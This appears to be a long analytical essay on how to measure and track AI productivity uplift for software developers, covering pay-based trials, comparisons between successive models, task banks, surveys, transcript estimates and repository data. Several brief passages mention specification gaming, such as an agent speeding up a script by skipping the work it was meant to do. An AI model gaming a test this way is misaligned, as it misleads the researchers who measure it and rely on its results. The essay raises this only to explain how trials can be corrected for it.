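
The most promising design for tracking a trend is a one-week trial that covers all of each developer's work and varies pay at random. It would be expensive and would still miss people who refuse to take part at any pay, but it would show whether selection was getting worse from one trial to the next.

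### Could the price of giving up AI be tracked?

If developers want increasing amounts of money to work without AI, that price might show how uplift is changing. Surveys already collect such prices from consumers. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans who use AI chatbots whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random for each person. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share who accepted each amount.

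The average price rose 27%, from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The median rose much faster, to about $11. The paper gives the 2025 median as both $3.39 and $2.27, so the increase was between 3.4-fold and fivefold. Over the same eight months, a task horizon that doubles every four months would quadruple. The median price seems to have roughly kept pace with that, and the average fell far behind. But the average counts no value above $500, an offer that 12% of users in the survey turned down, so it can't reflect a rise among the people who value AI most. METR's trial similarly missed the most committed AI users.

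These offers were also hypothetical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any resulting bias is probably similar in both surveys, which would make the change between surveys more reliable than the level in either one. For technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, and OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question about their teams' resources. METR considers its figure weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries, answers varied enormously, and employers receive most of the benefit from an employee's extra output. It suggests also asking employers, and actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

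Estimating uplift from the share of income people would give up to keep AI requires strong assumptions. A freelancer who is paid by results and cares only about income would break even on giving up 29% of it if AI made them 1 / (1 − 0.29), or 1.41, times as productive. An employee on a fixed salary might give up the same share because AI makes the work more pleasant, or because colleagues would still have it.

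For each task in a trial, researchers could ask developers for the lowest payment they would accept to do it without AI, then draw a payment at random. If the draw was at least as high as the stated price, the developer would do the task unaided for the amount drawn. Developers would have no reason to exaggerate their price, because it affects only whether the deal goes ahead. Tasks that they now withhold would at least get a price, and some would enter the control condition.

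Still, these prices would reflect what developers believe about AI. In early 2025, developers would probably have demanded extra pay to give up tools that were slowing them down. A rising price would be good evidence that trials were losing their no-AI control condition, but only indirect evidence that uplift was rising.

### When unaided work stops being a useful baseline

Control conditions also become more expensive as AI improves, because tasks take longer without AI relative to the same tasks with it. Suppose that tasks take two hours with AI and that half of the 720 tasks in a trial are done without it. At $150 an hour, developers' pay comes to $216,000 if AI makes no difference, $324,000 if it halves working time, and about $1.2 million if it makes the work ten times faster.

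If experts will not work without AI, it is also unclear which tasks to compare. A developer might spend two hours with AI on a tool that would take 20 hours to build by hand, and that they would not build without AI. Including the tool adds a 10x speed-up on something nobody would otherwise have made, but excluding it ignores part of what AI has changed. METR thinks the tasks in both its trials were probably a mixture of what developers would choose with AI and what they would choose without it, which makes the existing results harder to interpret too.

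Using AI may also change the code itself. If agents write most of a project, a developer assigned to work without AI must first read code that nobody on the team knows well. The control condition would then measure how hard it is to lose AI suddenly, rather than how the developer would have worked if AI had never existed. The projects in METR's first trial were ten years old on average, so their developers still had a realistic way of working without AI.

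Losing the no-AI baseline hardly matters to a company choosing between this year's model and last year's. But forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's need it, because they start from how much faster people work with AI than without it. A comparison of two models can show that people work 1.5 times faster with the newer one than with the older one, but the total uplift remains unknown unless someone has also measured the older model against no AI.

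## Can a newer model be compared with an older one instead of with no AI?

Trials that compare two models can show how much faster people work with each new generation. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud of METR described a pilot of this method on 30 November 2026. They randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing AI model to a particular use). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

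METR published the result as a research note, which gets less review than its main research posts and doesn't necessarily represent the organization's views. The study was a pilot on a single task, so it gives better evidence about whether the method works than about research in general.

Recruitment should be easier than in METR's earlier trials because nobody has to work without AI. If a task takes two hours with the newer model and 1.8 times as long with the older one, the older model would bring it to 3.6 hours, compared with the 20 hours that one developer in the repeat trial dreaded spending without AI. The cost is also predictable, since eight hours of work at $150 an hour comes to $1,200 per participant.

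Counting active human time also makes it easier to time people who run several agents at once. If the count leaves out time when the person does something else while an agent works, it measures how much of the person's time the task takes. But a model that could work alone for a day after ten minutes of instructions would then look extremely fast. Running the same task without a person would show how much of the result depends on the participant.

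### How large is a 1.8x gain?

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5 in June. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it roughly doubled between the two releases, so the pilot's gain would be about 1.8x per doubling. METR's two developer trials imply only about 1.17x per doubling, and at most about 1.33x. A 1.8x gain would require a horizon about 13 times longer at 1.17x per doubling, or about 4.5 times longer at the 1.31x per doubling that Kwa estimated from his game.

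Measured horizons are too uncertain to show which of these is closest. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so even if Fable 5's horizon were known to be exactly 24 hours, it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4.8 times as long as Opus 4.6's.

Another benchmark shows a larger difference between the same two models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a person's. This share was 4.17% for Opus 4.6 and 15.8% for Fable 5, although Fable 5 also had stronger agent scaffolding. Someone with many equally long projects of this kind could give each one to the AI first and redo the failures by hand. Even if checking took no time, switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 would cut their manual work only from 95.8% to 84.2% of the total, so a 3.8-fold increase in the benchmark score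 would make them just 1.14x as fast. This calculation ignores any help from partly successful attempts.

The 1.8x is also a gain on one task, and researchers do many other things. If speeding up code took 30% of a researcher's week with the older model and nothing else became faster, the bottleneck formula gives:

total gain = 1 / (0.7 + 0.3 / 1.8) = 1.15x

This is close to the 1.17x per doubling from the developer trials. The 30% is invented, so the agreement isn't evidence for either result, but it shows that both can be right.

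People may also change what they do when they get a better model. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) argues that the uplift in value should be at least the uplift on "old tasks", which people did before they had AI, and at most the uplift on "new tasks", which they do once they have it. The same reasoning applies to a change of model. If a researcher with the older model spends two hours a day speeding up code and six hours on other work, and the newer model makes the first task four times faster, the same day's work takes 6.5 hours instead of eight, a gain of 1.23x.

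The researcher then decides to spend four hours a day speeding up code and four on other work. That day's work would have taken 20 hours with the older model, so the gain on new tasks is 2.5x. The gain in value is between 1.23x and 2.5x, which is below the fourfold gain on the coding task. A trial that tests only the kind of work where a new model helps most will therefore overstate the overall gain, even after people have adjusted their work to the model.

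Making a script faster is probably such a task, because an agent can try many changes and measure each result within minutes, without human feedback. The gain between the same two models might be much smaller for designing a new evaluation, which models did badly at in METR's November tests.

### How the speed-up depends on the score

The pilot measured how long people with Fable 5 took to match the result reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6. A different target could have given a different speed-up. This would happen if, for example, everyone spent an hour reading the script and then improved it at a steady rate, with the rates chosen to match the pilot's result at eight hours.

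| Share of the older model's eight-hour improvement | Time with the older model | Time with the newer model | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.85 hours | 1.5x |
| 50% | 4.5 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7x |
| 100% | 8 hours | 4.4 hours | 1.8x |

The first hour matters less as the target gets harder, so the speed-up rises. It can instead fall if the newer model finds the easy improvements almost at once and then gets stuck where the older one does.

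The older model may never reach a very hard target. The LessWrong post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes AI agents working alone on a similar problem, training a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Fable found improvements to a leading program from the company Hiverge. Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could not, so they started from an earlier record-holding program and mostly shortened its training schedule, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. If the target requires a new idea that the older model doesn't find, the speed-up has no finite value, and reporting the difference in final results would be more informative.

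According to the post's title, Fable also leads at specification gaming, another term for reward hacking. In a speed trial, an agent might make a script faster by skipping work the script was supposed to do. If a newer model does this more often and nobody catches it, the trial will overstate the gain.

Small errors in the score can also cause large errors in the measured time, because improvement usually slows as the easy changes run out. Suppose people with Fable 5 are improving the score by two points an hour when they match the older model's result at 4.4 hours. If the older model's true result is three points lower or higher, they would match it after 2.9 or 5.9 hours, and the speed-up would be 2.8x or 1.4x. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing several target scores before the trial and reporting the time taken to reach each.

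### Chaining comparisons into an index

Several comparisons of this kind can form an index. If people are 1.8 times faster with model B than with model A, and 1.5 times faster with model C than with model B, then:

speed-up of C over A = 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7x

Researchers need to compare the next model only with C. This would let them follow uplift for years without asking anyone to use a very old model.

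Each comparison adds its own error to the combined estimate. On a log scale, the gains add up, and so do the squares of their standard errors if the comparisons use different participants. If two comparisons each have a standard error of 0.15, the combined standard error is 0.15 × √2 = 0.21, and the 95% interval around a combined gain of 2.7x runs from 1.8x to 4.1x.

The next table shows how errors grow over a longer chain. Its third column adds a random shift of about 20% to each comparison to account for differences in participants or instructions. That size matches the medical trials that *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* drew on. The last column shows the effect if every comparison overstates the gain by 10%.

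| Comparisons in the chain | 95% interval: multiply or divide by | Same, with a 20% shift in each | Total exaggeration at 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.59 | 1.10x |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.92 | 1.21x |
| 4 | 1.80 | 2.52 | 1.46x |
| 8 | 2.30 | 3.70 | 2.14x |

Random errors partly cancel, but a consistent bias multiplies at every step. The bias is also harder to notice, because adding participants narrows the interval without removing the bias. After eight comparisons, an index with this 10% bias would show uplift more than doubling even if newer models gave no added benefit.

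A standard error of 0.15 would take about 34 people per model, if their times varied as much as task times did in METR's first trial after adjusting for difficulty. Paying both groups for eight hours per person at $150 an hour would cost about $82,000, slightly more than developers were paid in the first trial. Reliably detecting a 1.8x gain would take about 18 people per model, while a 1.17x gain would take about 240. If gains are usually that small, testing every new release would be wasteful. At 1.17x per doubling, the gain after three doublings would be 1.6x, which would take about 27 people per model to detect.

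For the same reason, researchers should skip intermediate models where they can. Comparing A directly with C gives half the standard error of comparing A with B and then B with C, using the same total number of people. An occasional direct comparison would also check the chained estimates. If the two steps together give 2.7x and the direct comparison gives 1.9x, and the difference is too large to be chance, something other than the models has changed.

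Even a long chain needs one comparison with unaided work to give the total uplift. If people are 1.2 times faster with A than without AI, they are 3.2 times faster with C. If A slows them down as much as the tools in METR's first trial did, they are 2.3 times faster with C.

The returning developers' 1.22x from the repeat trial can't validly be multiplied by the pilot's 1.8x to give 2.2x. Nobody has measured the step from the tools of late 2025 to Opus 4.6, and the first figure is for maintaining open-source software while the second is for speeding up a training script. To connect the chain to a no-AI baseline, people would need to do the same task with one of the chain's models and with no AI. This comparison would be needed only once, so researchers could afford to pay participants far more than in an ordinary trial.

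Old results might sometimes connect a chain of comparisons between models to unaided work, without another control group. On METR's RE-Bench problems, human experts and AI agents started from the same code and had access to the same kind of computers. If the experts worked without AI, their results would serve as the baseline for new participants who attempt one of those problems with a model from the chain. The new participants would need skills similar to the experts', and the models must not have seen solutions in training.

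### What could break the chain

Companies withdraw old models, and researchers can't run a trial comparing two models once either is gone. They can still link a series of trials, each comparing a model with its successor, if every pair is available together for long enough. But they can't check the linked results later by comparing older and newer models directly. They also have to move quickly. By December 2026, only months after Fable 5 came out, people were already using Fable 5.2. Including an open-weight model in every trial would help, because anyone can download and keep it. It may be weaker than the best commercial models, but it would still be available in five years.

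Researchers who keep an older model for comparison also need to keep the software around it the same. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of how AI affects human performance. One solution they document is versioned evaluation infrastructure, which would let researchers record and reuse a particular setup. Without it, one comparison might measure the combined effect of a better model and a better coding tool, and the next could count the tool's improvement again.

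Participants may not be using the model the researchers assigned. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's own apps automatically sent some flagged Fable 5 prompts to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had replied. The same prompts got a refusal when sent through Anthropic's API. A trial could therefore measure either Fable 5 alone or the product as people use it, and should keep to one of these throughout the chain.

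Price also affects the comparison. According to SemiAnalysis figures quoted in *AI #197*, from the newsletter thezvi, the limits on Anthropic's $200-a-month subscription allow $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 but $2,460 worth of Fable 5.2, at the prices Anthropic charges programmers. A trial with unlimited access might find that people work fastest with Fable, the more expensive model, but subscribers might save it for their hardest problems and gain less from it overall.

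People's habits are harder to hold constant. Someone who uses Fable 5 every day may give it large jobs with brief instructions. If a trial then assigns them Opus 4.6, they may lose time until they remember to divide the work into smaller pieces. If this makes them 10% slower than an experienced Opus 4.6 user, a measured 1.8x gain is really 1.64x. The bias would recur whenever participants were used to the newer of the two models, so it would build up as in the last column of the table. Practice with the assigned model before the trial should reduce this bias. Testing a model on its release day could produce the opposite bias, because participants would not yet have learned what it can do.

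The task will eventually become too easy. A script can't run faster than the hardware allows, and once people reach that limit within an hour with either model, most of the remaining time goes to reading instructions. The measured gain then shrinks towards 1x however good the next model is. Researchers have to switch to a harder task before that happens, but the chain of comparisons then combines gains from different kinds of work. If people are 1.8 times as fast with B as with A on the first task, and 1.5 times as fast with C as with B on the second, they may not be 2.7 times as fast with C as with A on either task. Testing one pair of models on both tasks would show whether the gains were similar.

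Using one task at a time is risky even before the task becomes too easy. With more participants, researchers can measure the gain on that task more precisely, but they learn nothing about how gains vary between tasks. If this variation had a standard deviation of 0.4 in logarithms (an invented figure), one task with unlimited participants would put the average gain across all tasks between 0.8x and 3.9x, while 16 tasks would narrow the range to between 1.5x and 2.2x. Dividing the same number of participants among several tasks would therefore give a much better estimate of general progress.

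### A bank of tasks with known unaided times

Researchers could solve both the single-task problem and the missing-baseline problem by keeping a bank of perhaps 50 tasks that people had already done without AI. Whenever a new model came out, engineers would do the tasks with it. If a basic JavaScript interpreter takes 80 hours to write by hand and an engineer with the new model takes eight, the speed-up is 10x. Every model would be measured against the same unaided times, so researchers wouldn't need to link a chain of comparisons between successive models.

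This would be cheap for an uplift trial. If each task takes an hour with AI and engineers cost $200 an hour, 50 tasks would cost $10,000 per model. If results vary as much as they did in METR's first trial, a comparison of two models with one engineer per task could reliably detect a gain as small as about 1.4x. Using three engineers per task would cost $30,000 per model and could detect a gain of about 1.2x. Rare specialists would cost more, and neither figure includes the cost of building the task bank.

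The unaided times are the weak point, because the bank would depend mostly on tasks timed before engineers came to rely on AI. METR's time-horizon suite is the obvious source, but models can do many of its tasks without help, so timing an engineer on those would mostly measure how quickly they can hand the task to the model. Solutions to old tasks may also be in the models' training data. Estimating how long new tasks would take without AI avoids both problems, but then the speed-up is only as reliable as the estimate. If a task estimated at 80 hours would have taken 40, a calculated speed-up of 10x is really 5x.

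A wrong estimate of the unaided time matters much less for the trend. If engineers take eight hours with one model and five with the next, the gain is 1.6x whatever the unaided time was. The bank can therefore include new tasks whose unaided times are unknown, as long as researchers use them only to compare models. Since nobody can usefully do the same task twice, researchers need different people to do each task with each model, or at least a rotation in which everyone does half the tasks with each model.

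A fixed task bank also becomes less representative of engineers' work over time. A bank made when engineers built simple parts of web pages by hand would have included those tasks. AI now does most of this work, so a large speed-up on it is weak evidence of how much engineers gain in a normal week. Companies also have a strong incentive to train models on the kind of task a bank would contain, because such tasks are commercially valuable and easy to grade. Even if no model had seen the exact tasks, the measured gains would probably be larger than those in ordinary work.

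Paskov and colleagues describe standardized task libraries as another emerging solution. These would help different teams use the same tasks, but somebody would still have to replace old ones. Suppose researchers replace ten of the 50 tasks with each model generation, and one engineer does each new task with the outgoing model while another does it with the incoming one. At an hour per task and $200 an hour, the extra runs with the outgoing model would cost $2,000. Replacing tasks would keep the set closer to current work, and researchers could use the tasks kept from earlier generations to check whether the new ones had changed the trend.

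## Do surveys and work logs give a usable trend?

Surveys and work logs do not require anyone to give up AI, so researchers can easily repeat them as the tools change. But both rely on guesses about how long the work would have taken, or what it would have been worth, without AI. Workers make these guesses in surveys, and a language model usually makes them in log-based estimates. Any growth in uplift that these methods show is reliable only if the error in the guesses stays constant.

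### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts (*Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, 2026). People with unusual experiences of AI may have been more willing to answer.

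The median respondent said AI made their work 3x faster but only 1.4x to 2x as valuable, depending on which of three questions they answered. The first asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The second asked how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answered "two months" to the first question should have answered "half" to the third, but the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. Across the three questions, the highest median was 1.4 times the lowest, so a change of wording between surveys could look like a large change in uplift.

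METR asked one value question about three dates, with these median answers:

| Date | Value uplift | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, from memory | 1.3x | |
| March 2026 | 2x | 1.54x |
| March 2027, forecast | 2.5x | 1.25x |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the best models of early 2025 and early 2026 in METR's series, the time horizon grew about twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings. The reported value uplift therefore grew by about 1.13x per doubling, close to the 1.17x from METR's two trials. This agreement only weakly supports either figure, because the trials measured speed and the survey measured beliefs about value. Respondents also expected growth to slow, whereas the AI Futures Project forecasts that the gain (uplift − 1) will double every five months.

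### Remembering is not measuring again

All three figures come from one questionnaire. Someone who answers 2x for the present and knows that AI has improved will probably choose a lower number for last year, whatever happened in their own work. The series therefore partly reflects a general belief that AI is getting better. A repeated measurement would have asked people in March 2025 how much AI was helping them then. METR also treated a fall in reported value over time as a possible sign of a careless answer, although it removed only 10 of 359 respondents for all such problems combined.

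The remembered 1.3x matches what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, when AI was in fact slowing them down. The respondents may have accurately remembered a mistaken belief. If the trial's result also applied to them, and they overstated uplift by the same factor in both years, their 2x for March 2026 would really be about 1.3x. This is only a rough guide, because the respondents differed from the trial's developers and included many academics and managers.

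METR wants to survey the same people again. In 2027, respondents could report their current uplift and also what they remember it being in March 2026. If someone who reported 2x in 2026 later remembered it as 1.5x, that error would make their growth look a third larger than it was. METR could also compare the forecast of 2.5x with the uplift the same people report at the forecast date.

Surveying the same people again would keep changes in who answers from looking like changes in uplift, which matters when only 2% respond. But some would drop out, and those who had lost interest in AI might be the least likely to reply. Those who did reply would still be guessing how their work would go without AI, so a second survey would not correct an error they made both times. As of early December 2026, METR's list of research included no second survey.

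### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People can report a large speed-up honestly and still produce little more of value, because AI changes which tasks they do. The distinction between old tasks, from before people had AI, and new ones comes from METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), which defines three measures:

uplift on old tasks = time for the old tasks without AI / time for them with AI

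uplift on new tasks = time for the new tasks without AI / time for them with AI

uplift in value = value of the day's work with AI / value of the day's work without it

In one of METR's examples, a software engineer works eight hours a day on documents and pull requests. A document takes one hour, and a pull request takes five hours without AI but one hour with it. The day's value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer does best by spending four hours on each, with or without AI. That produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and 4 of each with it.

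uplift on old tasks = 8 / (4 + 0.8) = 1.67x

uplift on new tasks = (4 + 20) / 8 = 3x

uplift in value = √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) = 2.24x

The value figure lies between the other two because the engineer chooses the tasks. With AI, the engineer could do the old day's work in 4.8 hours and spend the rest of the day on more of the same mix, producing 1.67 times as much. They would switch to another mix only if it was worth more, so value must rise at least 1.67-fold. Without AI, the engineer could have produced a third of each item in the new day's work. They preferred the old mix, so it was worth at least a third of the new day's work, and value rose at most threefold.

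Economists use the same reasoning when they measure the cost of living. If they compare what last year's shopping costs at both years' prices, they overstate the rise, because people buy less of what has become expensive. If they use this year's shopping instead, they understate it. With AI, the time a task takes plays the role of price, and it falls, so the old tasks understate the gain and the new tasks overstate it.

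Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the result in *Formal Uplift*, assuming that doubling the amount of everything doubles its total value. They also assume that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose the most valuable mix of tasks. METR's first trial showed that neither is guaranteed. METR notes that people may also spend time on AI to learn skills they expect to need later. If the departures from these assumptions are large enough, the order of the three measures could reverse.

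METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Either Cunningham or Whitfill began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could build a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months, but he had done almost no such programming before, which suggests that the apps were not worth much to him. There is no limit to how far the uplift on tasks like these can exceed the uplift in value.

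The gap between the measures also tends to grow as AI improves. The table extends METR's example to other speed-ups on pull requests and keeps the time for documents at an hour.

| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 10x | 1.82x | 3.16x | 5.5x |
| 20x | 1.90x | 4.47x | 10.5x |

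From the first row to the last, uplift grows 1.4-fold on old tasks, 3.2-fold in value and sevenfold on new tasks. All three figures correctly describe the same improvement in AI. The value column depends on the assumption that extra pull requests remain useful, and would be closer to the old-task column if they soon stopped being worth much.

METR suspects that people tend to think of their new tasks when asked how much faster they work. Suppose an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would take 30 times as long without AI, and does everything else at the old speed. The week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3.9x, even if the website is worth little. Respondents' answers of 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value fit this explanation, though METR had expected a larger gap.

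In a trial where developers choose their own tasks, the result depends on whether they chose with AI in mind. Cunningham (2025) points out that most developers in METR's first trial were not yet using AI when they chose, so the trial came close to measuring uplift on old tasks. By the repeat, many developers planned their work around AI, which moved the trial towards new tasks. In the example with a 5x speed-up on pull requests, switching from old tasks to new ones raises the result from 1.67x to 3x without any change in the AI. Such a shift could explain part of the 1.45x gain between the trials. But developers also withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which would have moved the repeat back towards old tasks.

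### Evidence that the answers are too high

The value questions reduce the problem of new tasks, but people can still misjudge value. METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group in the survey. METR thinks this may be because its staff knew about the early-2025 gap between perceived and measured speed and lowered their answers accordingly. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer opportunities for AI to help.

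METR examined the answers of seven people who reported value uplift of 10x or more on at least two questions. In two cases, METR could see public results of the work and was confident that the person had overstated the gain. Two other accounts did not fit METR's sense of what agents could do, and two contained too little information to judge. In the remaining case, METR thought agents were doing an impressive amount of work but suspected that the gain was more in speed or volume than in value. These most extreme answers had little influence on the median, so the review is better evidence against claims of 10x than against a median of 2x.

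The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI. For a freelancer, that implies an uplift at the low end of the reported range. But the figure is weak evidence, because METR used Claude Opus 4.6 to guess each salary from the person's employer and location, and some people named more than their estimated salary. METR also asked the question only once, so the answers can't show a trend.

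### Estimating unaided time from transcripts

Work logs at least show what people did with AI and roughly how long it took. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day, she calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

Deng measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message, with overlapping sessions counted once. For the time without AI, GPT-4o first summarized each transcript, keeping the changes to the code. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful results by hand. Deng told GPT-5 to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that an agent had introduced.

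The estimates ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, including sampling error. They cover only work done with Claude Code, which most staff used for part of the day. The last column below spreads each person's saving over an eight-hour day, assuming no gain on other work.

| Person | Hours a day with Claude Code | Average main agents at once | Time savings factor | Speed-up over an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
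| A | 11.3 | 2.3 | 11.6x | 11.6x |
| B | 4.1 | 1.5 | 6.3x | 3.7x |
| C | 3.9 | 1.4 | 5.1x | 3.0x |
| D | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.9x | 1.7x |
| E | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.3x | 1.9x |
| F | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.2x | 1.9x |
| G | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.1x | 1.2x |

The median factor falls from 3.9x on assisted work to 1.9x over the whole day. Person A is an exception, who uses Claude Code for more than eight hours a day and often has ten or more terminal sessions open. People who ran more agents at once had higher factors, but they may also have given the extra agents less valuable work.

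Even the last column is probably too high, because most of GPT-5's errors in estimating the time without AI were overestimates. Deng compared its estimates with 34 made by staff, 26 of them by people looking at their own transcripts, and found that GPT-5 was within a factor of two to three on average. If GPT-5 doubled the unaided time for person E, the speed-up over the day would be 1.25x instead of 1.9x. The staff estimates were also guesses, not measured times, so the comparison can't reveal errors that GPT-5 and the staff shared.

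Several features of the method inflate the estimate. GPT-5 tended to treat a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It read each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice when someone undid it or started again in a new session. It also based its time estimates on a generic experienced engineer, while METR's staff mostly did work they specialized in and would have finished sooner.

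Even a perfect estimate of unaided time would overstate value uplift, because people would not have done some of the work without AI. In one sample of eight pull requests, such work made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. Among person A's transcripts that Deng describes, the largest factor was 196x, for a request to evaluate 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that this would take 13 hours by hand, and few people would spend that long on it. Deng therefore regards the factors as a "soft upper bound" on uplift, both on assisted tasks and overall.

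The same difficulty affects estimates for the whole economy. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic used Claude conversations to estimate that Claude could raise productivity by about 17%. They combined an 80% time saving with tasks that make up 11% of work, weighted by wages. METR thinks the result is probably too high, because the estimated time saving is for requests that people chose to bring to Claude. Someone may use Claude to translate a paragraph five times faster but still do most of their translation work without it.

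### The Codex repository

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to follow one project over time. It examined the work of 41 core contributors to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to make each merged change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate for each change, spread it across the days the contributor worked on it, and calculated each contributor's daily total.

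| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | Days with at least 12 hours of unaided effort | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The last column is weaker evidence of AI's help than it appears, even though no engineer could do more than 24 hours of work in a day without help. The rise from 2.0% to 8.2% starts from only two days of work, and the share fell before it rose. An engineer who worked on a large change for a week but saved it to the repository once would also appear to have done it all in a day, and Epoch had no record of actual working days to check for this.

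These exceptional days can become four times as common while engineers' total output rises much less. If daily totals follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the shares of days above 12 and 24 hours determine the whole curve. On that curve, the median day rose only from about 5.9 hours of unaided effort to 6.3 over the year, and the mean from about 7.5 to 10. Measured from the low third quarter of 2025, the mean rose 1.8-fold, from about 5.5 hours to 10. A time horizon that doubled every four months would have grown eightfold in a year.

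The Codex figures measure the size of the output, so they would also rise if engineers worked longer hours or if AI wrote more elaborate code. Epoch considers them an upper bound on the time saved. For measuring a trend, the method has a clear advantage over a survey because the same models judged every change, old and new. The highest of the three models' estimates was typically 2.5 times the lowest, but the models ranked the changes almost identically.

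### Would a stable bias be enough?

Forecasters already use biased surveys to estimate how fast uplift is growing. The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift but argues that the reported growth is informative unless that bias "has been significantly increasing over time". It compares two surveys that used different averages, a median for the earlier and a geometric mean for the later.

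If people always overstate their speed-up by the same factor, the reported speed-up grows at the true rate, but the reported gain (the speed-up minus 1), which the AI Futures Project extrapolates, does not. For example, if they overstate it by a factor of 1.5, reports of 2x and then 4x correspond to true speed-ups of 1.33x and 2.67x. Both the reported and true speed-ups double, but the reported gain triples, from 1 to 3, while the true gain grows fivefold, from 0.33 to 1.67. In this case, the constant bias would make the forecast too slow.

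The bias is unlikely to stay constant over several years, mainly because of task substitution. In the pull-request example, uplift on new tasks overstates value by 6% when AI makes coding twice as fast and by 74% when it makes coding ten times as fast. Between those two points, answers about speed would therefore exaggerate growth in value by a factor of 1.6, even if people judged every task time correctly. To explain all the growth from 1.3x to 2x in METR's survey, the bias in answers about value would need to have grown by a factor of 1.54 within a year. That seems large for answers about value, but no repeated survey has tested it.

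Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, describes similar problems with inferring uplift from the amount of code people write. He expects longer code for the same function to inflate the figures by a roughly constant factor, though the inflation could get worse if people stop reading what agents write. He thinks the bias from writing code for fun or out of habit probably grows with uplift. But even barely useful code has some value if people choose sensibly. If someone thinks it worth spending an hour with AI on a task that would take 25 hours without it, the result must be worth at least as much as an hour of their normal work. Each of the 25 unaided hours is therefore worth at least a twenty-fifth of a normal hour.

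People who hear about the perception gap could lower their estimates, as METR's staff may have done, which would make their answers less exaggerated. As people forget what working without AI was like, their answers could become more or less exaggerated.

Transcripts can also miss growth in uplift, because they cover only work done with AI. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If AI makes assisted work four times faster, and a developer's time on such work rises from 10 to 20 hours of a 40-hour week, their total speed-up rises from 1.75x to 2.5x while the time savings factor stays at 4x. If the added tasks are harder for AI, the factor could fall while total uplift rises.

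Logs are easier to correct than surveys. Researchers can record how much of the week developers spent without AI, and they can rescore old transcripts when they adopt a better model as judge. They can't reword a 2025 survey question and collect new answers from that time. METR has published only one month of transcript estimates, so its method doesn't yet provide a trend.

The surest way to test either method is to run it alongside an uplift trial with the same people. One comparison shows how large the bias is, and a second, a year or more later, would show whether it had changed. METR's own trial of early 2025 is the only study it knows of that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

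## Has the output of software firms risen with the benchmarks?

Three large studies from 2026 use records of what developers produced, which avoids the guesswork in surveys and transcript estimates. Developers with coding agents produce far more code than before, but the increase in finished software is much smaller.

### Comparing early adopters with late ones

These studies compare firms and developers that started using AI at different times, because they have no control condition. Suppose firm A gets coding agents a year before firm B. Over that year, output rises by 30% at A and 10% at B. If A would also have grown by 10% without agents, the agents made its output 1.3 / 1.1 = 1.18 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

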